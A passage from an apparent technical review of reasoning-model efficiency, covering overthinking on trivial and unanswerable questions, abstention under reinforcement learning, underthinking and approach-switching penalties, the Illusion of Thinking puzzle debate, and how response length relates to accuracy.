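Re-checking corrected three answers and spoiled two, which raised the number right from 82 to 83. It failed to catch 15 other mistakes. Someone who examined only the 83 correct responses would see the three corrections but miss the spoiled answers and the uncaught mistakes. Huang and colleagues measured redundant steps only in correct responses. The 92 per cent figure from Chen and colleagues also leaves out every response that never contained a right answer, though a better check would have helped those most.

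Chen and colleagues have some evidence on how much checking is worth keeping. They trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its own responses. When the shortened versions ended at the first correct solution, the trained model scored 91.0 per cent on MATH-500 with an average of 1,016 tokens. When they kept one more correct solution as a check, it scored 92.8 per cent with 1,331 tokens. The untrained model scored 93.0 per cent with 2,408 tokens. Keeping the check therefore came with 315 more tokens per response and nine more correct answers out of 500. The untrained model used another 1,077 tokens and got only one more answer right.

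## Effort spent on trivial and unanswerable questions

Reasoning models write at length even when extra reasoning can't help, either because they already have the right answer or because the question leaves out a fact needed to answer it.

### Basic arithmetic

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave 53 models 14 elementary tasks, such as sorting a list, dividing one number by another and finding a median. A program generated the problems afresh from numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, so the models could not have memorised the answers. To combine accuracy and length in one number, they defined an Overthinking Score:

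$$
E=1-\frac{T-T_{\min}}{T_{\max}-T_{\min}},\qquad
\text{score}=\frac{2AE}{A+E}
$$

Here *A* is the model's accuracy as a fraction and *T* is its average number of output tokens. *T*<sub>min</sub> and *T*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest averages among all the models, so the efficiency *E* runs from 0 for the model that uses the most tokens to 1 for the one that uses the fewest. A high score is good, despite the score's name. The score is low if either accuracy or efficiency is low, so a model with 90 per cent accuracy and an efficiency of 0.1 scores only 0.18.

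The table shows some of the results, with accuracy under a limit of 1,024 tokens in the last column.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Score | Accuracy under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | 0.863 | not reported |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | 0.352 | 53.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 6,781 | 0.234 | 44.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 | 0.697 | not reported |
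| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 | 0.646 | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 3,608 | 0.727 | 35.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues summarise the gap in length between reasoning and standard models with figures from one model of each kind, about 6,780 tokens for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 378 for Phi-4. The Qwen3 models averaged between about 2,800 and 3,600 tokens, still roughly ten times as many as most models without reasoning.

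Reasoning lowered accuracy for Phi-4 but raised it by almost 16 points for the smaller Phi-4-mini. Some of these problems are not trivial for a language model, since a list could hold 64 numbers, and writing down running totals helps a model add them. The waste is clearer on single problems. Phi-4 correctly answered 846 ÷ 18 in 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning got the same answer by long division, then checked it by multiplication, prime factors and estimation, and used 1,456 tokens.

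A little reasoning can help even on this kind of task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84 per cent at its minimal effort setting, 96 per cent at low, and 97 per cent at both medium and high.

The fall in accuracy under the token limit is harder to interpret. Phi-4-reasoning lost 19 points and Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost 25. Srivastava and colleagues report a larger fall, from 72 to 44 per cent, because they take the first figure from Phi-4-reasoning and the second from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Much of the loss probably comes from responses being cut off before they state a final answer. The two models averaged 1,013 and 1,022 tokens under the limit, so nearly every response must have reached it. Qwen3-14B's score for following instructions, which here mainly means putting the answer in a box, fell from 99.3 to 49.9 per cent.

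The standard prompt gave only the task, the numbers and the answer format, without asking the models to be brief. When Srivastava and colleagues instead asked Phi-4-reasoning to answer in as few tokens as possible, it used 2,235 tokens rather than 6,066 and lost only 3.9 points. That is still over nine times what Phi-4 used with the same instruction. The experiment with the limit shows that these models don't shorten their responses to fit a limit they haven't been told about, not that they need thousands of tokens for arithmetic.

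### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested questions that look like ordinary mathematics problems but lack something needed to solve them. They made these in three ways:

- A program wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(*a* + *b*)?"
- For 300 elementary problems, they swapped the questions around, so that a story about cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has.
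- They removed one necessary fact from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 harder MATH problems, and checked that the result was no longer solvable.

The problems with a fact removed allow the fairest comparison, because each has a complete original. In one GSM8K problem, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 metres per sprint, and the question is how far he runs in a week. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. If the sprint length is removed, he still runs 9 sprints a week, so the total is 9*d* metres, where *d* is the unknown length. Each value of *d* gives a different total, so further reasoning cannot determine the answer. A good response explains this in two or three lines and asks for the length. A model that assumes a sprint is 100 metres will answer 900 metres, which nothing in the question supports.

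The next table gives average response lengths on GSM8K with and without the missing fact, and how often each model abstained, meaning it declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Abstained when fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
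| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

When a fact was missing, the models without reasoning wrote slightly less, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Except for o1, the reasoning models also abstained less often. Abstention depended heavily on how obvious the gap was. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84.3 per cent of the mismatched stories but on only 3.8 per cent of the MATH problems, where it averaged 7,268 tokens. Its 6 per cent abstention rate on the bare formulas is stranger, since an undefined variable is about as obvious as a gap can be. Asked for the value of *a* with no other information, it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

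To check whether the models noticed the gap, Fan and colleagues split each trace at its paragraph breaks and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the question was solvable. On the GSM8K problems, R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5 per cent of its traces, on average at about the second step, yet the traces ran to 54 steps. Since R1 abstained on 16.5 per cent of these problems, it must have expressed doubt and still answered on at least 79 per cent. s1.1 expressed doubt every time and still answered 84 per cent of the problems. In a sample trace, s1.1 kept rereading the question, proposing an assumption, doubting it and starting again.

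Fan and colleagues give the rate of doubt only for incomplete questions, so a high rate might partly reflect a tendency to express doubt on every question. But R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about ten times as often per response when a fact was missing, which suggests that the doubt was mostly a reaction to the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't state this in their responses.

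### Abstention on a wider range of questions

Results are similar for unanswerable questions outside mathematics. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 35,000 of them, drawn from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. As in the missing-premise experiments, the models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning traces than in their final answers.

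Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. A prompt that described when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model.

Both reasoning models in that comparison learned by imitating reasoning traces, so they don't directly show the effect of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised training and training on human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But on questions that lacked necessary context, abstention dropped sharply earlier, in the supervised stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions.

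The evidence on invented facts, a related problem, is also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models invented fewer facts after a full sequence of supervised and reinforcement learning, and another in which reinforcement learning often led them to invent more, even after supervised training.

### Why training might discourage abstaining

A verifiable reward requires a reference answer, so the usual training sets contain only questions that have one. A response that says "this question has no answer" never matches the reference and always scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever *p* is above 0. The reward also does not penalize length, so another attempt is always at least as good as stopping without an answer.

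Under GRPO, when some responses to a question are right, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so an abstention, which is usually short, gets a much larger penalty per token than a long wrong answer.

This would explain why the models abstain less often. It would also explain why they write more, because an incomplete question resembles a hard one that the model hasn't solved yet, and training on hard questions teaches the model to try another approach. Wu and colleagues saw longer responses spread to easy questions in much the same way.

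Fan and colleagues instead hypothesize that overthinking comes from a lack of limits on length during reinforcement learning, and that models trained on other models' outputs inherit it. To support this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to the incomplete formulas. On GSM8K, its responses became longer for both complete and incomplete questions, and it abstained less often. This shows that overthinking passes easily from one model to another, but it doesn't explain why R1 overthinks.

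### Training on questions without an answer

If the problem comes from training only on answerable questions, adding unanswerable ones should reduce it. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's abstention rate by more than 80 per cent. Making 10 per cent of the training questions unanswerable restored much of the abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

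*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found a larger drawback. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, first on worked examples and then with GRPO on a mixture in which about 30 per cent of the questions had no answer. On those questions, the model earned 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it lost 1 point for saying "I don't know", a penalty meant to stop it from abstaining on everything.

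| Version of the model | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Trained with them | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between 4.4 and 68.1 per cent strongly supports the explanation. Training only on answerable questions nearly eliminated abstention, including mistaken abstention on answerable questions. However, the untrained model already abstained less on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, so reinforcement learning did not destroy a working ability to tell them apart.

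Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. Against the version trained without unanswerable questions, which is the more relevant baseline, the method loses about 10 points of accuracy. The model trained with it abstained on about 20 per cent more of the answerable questions, so roughly half of the extra abstentions seem to have replaced correct answers.

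Average response length rose slightly at the start of training and then fell steadily, as one would expect if the model had learned to stop when it found a gap. But small models often write less during reinforcement learning anyway, and Liang and colleagues give no length curve for the version trained without unanswerable questions.

The full DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 52.2 per cent of the same unanswerable questions. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but wasn't trained to reason at length, abstained on 58.4 per cent. On a second test set the gap was much wider, with R1 abstaining on 9.1 per cent and V3 on 31.2 per cent. Both differences are in the direction the explanation predicts, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

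### Questions beyond the model's ability

A question can also have an answer that the model cannot find. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the Countdown number puzzle, using three to eight numbers and models of up to several hundred billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without special instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up in less than 1 per cent of cases and the other models never did. When the prompt encouraged them to admit that they could not solve a puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model sometimes did so, but gpt-oss-120b still did not. The study appeared in July 2026, but the models all date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

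In 57 to 68 per cent of the failures, the model presented a plausible derivation with a hidden error, such as using a number twice. With a prompt that allowed giving up, Qwen3-32B wrote two to three times as many tokens when it wrongly persisted as when it stopped.

Guan and colleagues changed the reward to +1 for a right answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability *p* of being right then earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so giving up is better when *p* is below one half. More generally, if the reward for a wrong answer is −*c*, the model should attempt a question only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 75 per cent when *c* = 3 and zero when *c* = 0, which is the ordinary correctness reward.

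The new reward can't reinforce a response that the model never produces. Guan and colleagues therefore added a copy of each wrong answer, with the ending replaced by an admission of failure and a summary of the attempt, and gave the copy a reward of 0. The table shows how this changes the advantages when the model writes eight responses to a question.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of giving up | Advantage of a wrong answer |
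|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none sampled | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.84 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| 7 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −2.50 |

Training now favours giving up on puzzles the model rarely solves and discourages giving up on those it usually solves. With a plain correctness reward, the model gets no signal from a question when none of the answers are right, so it learns nothing from the questions it should give up on.

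After this training, the share of failures in which Qwen3-8B answered wrongly instead of giving up fell from 65.5 to 7.0 per cent, and for Qwen3-14B from 78.6 to 1.0 per cent. Guan and colleagues report that the models solved about as many puzzles as before, including Sudoku puzzles, which were not in the training data. It is less certain that the training saves tokens, because the copies keep the whole failed attempt and change only its ending. They train the model to admit failure after a long search but give it no direct reason to end the search sooner.

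## Stopping too soon and switching between approaches

A long trace can contain little work on any one idea if the model starts many approaches to a problem and finishes none.

### Switching in right and wrong answers

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this habit underthinking. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They divided each response into "thoughts", stretches of text that follow one approach. To find the boundaries, they read some of QwQ's responses and collected expressions that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". Another language model then located these expressions in every response and judged whether the approach really changed at each one.

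On average, the reasoning models' wrong answers were more than three times as long as their right ones and switched approach about five times as often. Ordinary models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

Difficulty could explain much of this, because harder problems lead to both more switches and more wrong answers. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes that explanation. Wang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each 2024 AIME problem from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On average, 61.3 per cent of responses were right, but choosing the shortest of eight raised accuracy to 74.4 per cent. Wrong attempts therefore tend to be longer even on the same problem. This still doesn't show that switching causes failure, since a model may switch because it is already stuck.

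### The underthinking score

To find out whether the models had abandoned good ideas, Wang and colleagues gave each thought to two other reasoning models, along with the problem and its correct answer, and asked whether the thought could lead to that answer if carried through. They counted a thought as promising if at least one of the two gave it the highest confidence score. More than 70 per cent of wrong responses contained at least one promising thought, often near the start.

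The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first promising thought:

$$
\text{underthinking score}=1-\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\hat{T}_1}{T_1}+\frac{\hat{T}_2}{T_2}+\dots+\frac{\hat{T}_N}{T_N}\right)
$$

Here *N* is the number of wrong responses, *T<sub>i</sub>* is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *T̂<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens up to the end of the first promising thought. If a response has no promising thought, *T̂<sub>i</sub>* equals *T<sub>i</sub>* and the response scores 0, on the assumption that the model did not understand the problem.

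In one example, QwQ was given two equations that resemble those of ellipses. It made a sound start by recognising the resemblance in its first thought, which took 411 tokens. It then went through 24 more thoughts, used another 7,270 tokens and finished with a guess. The score is 1 − 411/7,681, or 0.946. The response was long, but its thoughts averaged only about 300 tokens.

| Test | QwQ: accuracy | QwQ: score | R1: accuracy | R1: score |
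|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | 84.3% | 58.2 | 92.5% | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 48.3 | 73.2% | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 65.0 | 73.3% | 37.0 |

The scores in the table are percentages. R1 was the more accurate model on all three tests, but its underthinking score was lower only on the AIME, where that score is based on just eight wrong responses.

Errors by the judging models probably inflate these scores. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 90 final thoughts already known to be correct or incorrect, and the judges wrongly approved about 18 per cent of the incorrect ones. If a response contains ten incorrect thoughts and the judges' errors are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is 87 per cent. The errors are probably not independent, but the 70 per cent figure is still weak evidence by itself. The original model also may not have been able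 to turn a promising start into a complete solution.

### A penalty on switching

Wang and colleagues then discouraged switching while the model was writing, without retraining it. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Their method, TIP, lowers the logits *z* of words that introduce a new approach:

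$$
\hat{z}_{t,v}=\begin{cases}z_{t,v}-\alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switching word and } t<\Psi+\beta\\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

Ψ is the position where the current thought began, α is the strength of the penalty and β is its duration in tokens. Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600. A penalty of 3 divides the odds of a word by about 20, so the probability of a switching word falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. After 600 tokens on the same thought, the model can switch without penalty.

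| Model and test | Accuracy without and with TIP | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, MATH-500 (hardest level) | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-distilled 32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case. But the largest gain came with the smallest relative drop in switching words, and R1 gained only one point while its switching words fell by more than half. If premature switching caused most of the errors, the gains should have been largest where switching fell most. An instruction to finish every idea had less effect than the penalty, leaving R1 with 12.0 switching words per response and 72.4 per cent accuracy.

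*ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the steps of long reasoning traces and compares several kinds of failure, offers a possible reason for the small gains. Responses were about equally likely to be correct whether or not the model abandoned a branch of its reasoning. On some tasks the model later resumed only about 20 per cent of the branches it had dropped, and on others up to about 70 per cent. When it didn't resume one, it often found another route. Abandoning a branch therefore mostly used extra tokens. Leaving a complete, correct solution was more harmful. Between a sixth and a third of the failed responses had contained one, and the model rarely went back to it.

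### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Competition problems make it hard to study how effort changes with difficulty, because nobody can make an AIME problem slightly harder while keeping everything else the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) instead used four puzzles whose size, *N*, they could increase one step at a time. A simulator checked every move.

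| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving any backwards | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings when *N* = 3 |
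| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into a target stack, moving only blocks at the top | Roughly proportional to *N* |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 responses per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. They also compared the models at equal token use, letting the non-reasoning models make more attempts and counting a success if any attempt was right.

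On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero.

The number of reasoning tokens rose with puzzle size at first, then fell near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most responses were still far below the token limit. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues regard the drop as a basic limit on how these models scale their effort.

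"The Illusion of Thinking" extracted every complete solution from Claude's Tower of Hanoi reasoning traces. With one to four disks, later solutions were right less often than early ones, which is overthinking. With five to seven disks, later solutions were right somewhat more often. With eight or more, no solution was right, and the model often stuck with an early wrong one.

The fall in effort counts as underthinking only if more reasoning would have solved the larger puzzles. The rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi is simple and well known, so most of the extra work on a large puzzle is writing out moves. Training may also have taught the models to avoid very long responses, as the length cap probably did in Mu and colleagues' runs.

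### Replies on output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

The most widely discussed reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen credits to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen argues that the experiments measured how much text a model would write out rather than how well it could reason. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, and the second figure exceeds the limit. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

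The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they misjudge how much they can write and stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models made wrong moves long before the end. The first mistake came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that only shortened its list would make correct moves until it stopped. Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of their study.

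*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports their answer. It required Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models to give a complete Tower of Hanoi solution in one response, and no outputs were truncated.

Lawsen's objection about River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those versions as failures by the models. They have since limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their conclusion holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 crossings.

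Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can carry out a long procedure itself. Both points seem right, and they concern different abilities. For someone who needs the moves, it makes sense to let the model write code. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise argues for handing work to tools when extended reasoning fails, and attributes the failures to limits on the model's attention.

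Shojaee and colleagues also found that models did no better when given the algorithm, but this finding is less convincing for Checker Jumping than for Hanoi. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, while the Checker Jumping algorithm tries each legal move and backs up after a dead end, so the model still had to search for the solution.

### Later models on the same puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate output length from puzzle difficulty by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, restarting it each time from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Beyond that size, it also used fewer tokens per request. Because each request needed only a short answer, the length of the full solution can't be the whole reason for the drop in effort.

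On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so every actor always stays with an agent. This takes 197 crossings but almost no search. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

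In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They report abrupt falls in accuracy, often of more than 50 per cent, and no reliable benefit from longer reasoning. They argue that a model that understood the procedure would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests pattern matching.

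But their own formula for Hanoi predicts an abrupt fall in accuracy even if the model's reasoning doesn't change. If each move is right with probability *p*, the whole solution is right with probability *p* raised to the number of moves. At *p* = 0.995, the model would solve 86 per cent of puzzles with five disks, 53 per cent with seven, 28 per cent with eight and under 1 per cent with ten. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate soon makes most solutions fail.

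Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that errors on Checker Jumping cluster on a few steps. They put the best strategy in the prompt, allowed no tools, and had a program call the model separately for each move. On the hardest steps, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 went wrong more than half the time, usually because they lost or added one checker in a long row of identical ones. Voting among repeated answers didn't help much because the model tended to make the same mistake each time.

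Looking further ahead did help. In one case with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD uses this effect by having the model write eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions when repeated answers disagree, then taking a vote. With LEAD, GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which need 323 moves. For the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested, accuracy had already collapsed at four checkers of each colour.

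Attempts at that size used about 43.5 million tokens on average, even though GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting. The result shows that later models can follow these procedures much further if a program controls the process, but it doesn't show that they can do so in a single trace. Both 2026 studies were out by April, and stronger models have been released since.

### Persistence and stubbornness

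A model should keep working on an approach when finishing it is a better use of tokens than starting another. Suppose that the current approach will succeed with probability *p* after *r* more tokens, and a new one with probability *q* after *s* tokens. If the two are independent and the model can recognise a correct solution, the expected cost is

$$
\text{continue first: } r+(1-p)\,s,\qquad \text{switch first: } s+(1-q)\,r
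$$

If a model will try the other approach when the first fails, its chance of success is the same whether it continues or switches first. To use fewer tokens on average, it should continue first when *p*/*r* is greater than *q*/*s*, where *p* and *q* are the chances that the current and new approaches succeed, and *r* and *s* are the tokens each still needs. For example, suppose the current approach has a 40 per cent chance and needs 500 more tokens, while a new one has a 60 per cent chance and needs 3,000. Continuing first uses 2,300 tokens on average, and switching first uses 3,200. If the current approach relies on a misread number, though, *p* is close to zero and the model should switch immediately. The tokens it has already used don't affect the calculation.

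TIP's penalty depends only on the number of tokens since the current thought began, not on *p*, so it discourages leaving a flawed approach as strongly as leaving a sound one. If a model identifies a fatal mistake after 50 tokens, switching is still penalized for another 550.

The tuning results suggest that this matters. At α = 20, which practically bans switching words, accuracy on the 2022 and 2023 AIME was 39.4 per cent when the ban lasted 300 tokens and 38.0 per cent when it lasted 600. At α = 3, accuracy peaked at 39.8 per cent with a duration of 600 tokens and was 37.1 per cent with 700. These differences are small and uneven, so chance may explain some of them.

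There is also evidence that models persist too long. Claude stuck with early wrong solutions to the larger puzzles, and *Re²* found that models patched flawed starts when restarting would have worked better. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites research in which DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to framings of a problem it had already explored. Penalizing switching could make any of these habits worse.

*SteadyThought* (2026) criticises methods that suppress switching indiscriminately. It trains the model, at points where it might switch, to prefer continuing a promising approach while leaving it free to explore others. Identifying promising approaches is harder on a new problem than in training. In training, a developer can let the model finish an approach and check the answer, but on a new problem the model has to estimate its chance of success from unfinished work. The probes that Zhang and colleagues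 trained would not be enough for this, because they were used only on completed answers.

### Both faults in one model

The same habit can cause both overthinking and underthinking. A model might, for example, tend to write "alternatively" and switch approaches every few hundred tokens, regardless of its progress. On an easy problem, it has usually found the answer by then, so the new approach is a redundant check, but on a hard problem it abandons an unfinished attempt. GRPO can reinforce this habit whenever the response ends in a right answer, even if the switch was unnecessary.

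R1 both overthinks and underthinks by the two available measures. Its outcome efficiency on MATH-500 was 51.0 per cent, so much of its text came after it first reached a right answer. On the hardest problems in the same set, its underthinking score was 65.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues describe a general mismatch between effort and difficulty, in which models write too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones.

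Average length hides this, as two invented models show. Each answers one easy and one hard question.

| Model | Easy question | Hard question | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 tokens, stops soon after a right answer | 7,000 tokens, completes one approach and is right | 4,000 |
| B | 4,000 tokens, right after 500 and then re-checks | 4,000 tokens, starts twelve approaches and finishes none | 4,000 |

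Model B overthinks the easy question and underthinks the hard one, yet its average response length is the same as model A's. Separate averages for easy and hard questions would reveal this difference, but not whether a 7,000-token response followed one approach or twenty. If a length penalty in training or a lower effort setting in a product makes responses shorter, the average alone doesn't show whether the model dropped redundant checks or began to abandon hard problems sooner.

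## Whether longer reasoning makes answers more accurate

Studies of response length disagree about whether longer reasoning raises accuracy, partly because they compare different things. Each kind of comparison can mislead in a different way.

| What the researcher compares | What could mislead |
|---|---|
| Responses to different questions | Hard questions draw longer responses and more mistakes |
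| Several responses to the same question | An early mistake can make a response both long and wrong |
| One model, when a program or prompt makes it write more or less | The model may be in a situation its training didn't cover |
| Models trained to write at different lengths | The training may change more than length |

### Different questions

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses to each question in GSM8K and MATH from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek distilled the first from R1 by training it on R1's outputs. The second, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was made by training the distilled model further with reinforcement learning. On MATH, the distilled model's correct responses averaged 2,907 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,521. DeepScaleR's correct responses averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect ones 6,106.

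Longer responses can be less accurate on average even if longer reasoning helps on every question, because harder questions tend to get longer responses. Suppose a model solves an easy question 90 per cent of the time with 500 tokens and 95 per cent with 1,000. It solves a hard one 20 per cent of the time with 4,000 tokens and 30 per cent with 8,000. More reasoning helps on both questions, but the 8,000-token responses are still less accurate than the 500-token ones.

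Su and colleagues found good evidence that question difficulty affects response length. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that both it and the distilled model got right in all ten attempts. On questions that only DeepScaleR got right every time, it averaged 2,833 tokens. DeepScaleR's answers were all correct in both groups, so mistakes can't explain the extra length.

DeepScaleR did not always reason longer on harder questions. It averaged 6,646 tokens on questions that it solved at least once but the distilled model never solved, and 5,846 on questions that neither model ever solved. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that trace length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

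The length limit probably also exaggerates the gap. Su and colleagues stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens, so many of the long failures may have been cut off before giving an answer.

### Several attempts at the same question

Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The distilled model was most accurate with its second-shortest responses on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. The shortest response was correct for more than 60 per cent of questions.

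This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that choosing the shortest of eight attempts raised accuracy on the AIME. But the comparison doesn't show that length causes mistakes, because a model that makes a mistake early may write more while trying to correct it.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested s1-32B, a Qwen model they had trained to imitate 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. For each AIME problem, they sampled responses until one stayed under a chosen length. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 tries per problem. To their surprise, accuracy fell as they loosened the limit. In one problem they inspected, the response under a tight limit went straight to the right approach, while the one under a looser limit backtracked a lot. They suggest that short responses tend to be those that were on the right track from the start.

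Suppose 70 per cent of a model's attempts start well, take 2,000 tokens and are right 90 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent start badly, take 6,000 tokens and are right 40 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If a developer stopped every attempt at 2,000 tokens, nearly all the attempts that started badly would be wrong, and overall accuracy would drop to about 63 per cent. The extra reasoning therefore improves accuracy, even though the longer attempts are right less often.

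### Forcing a model to continue

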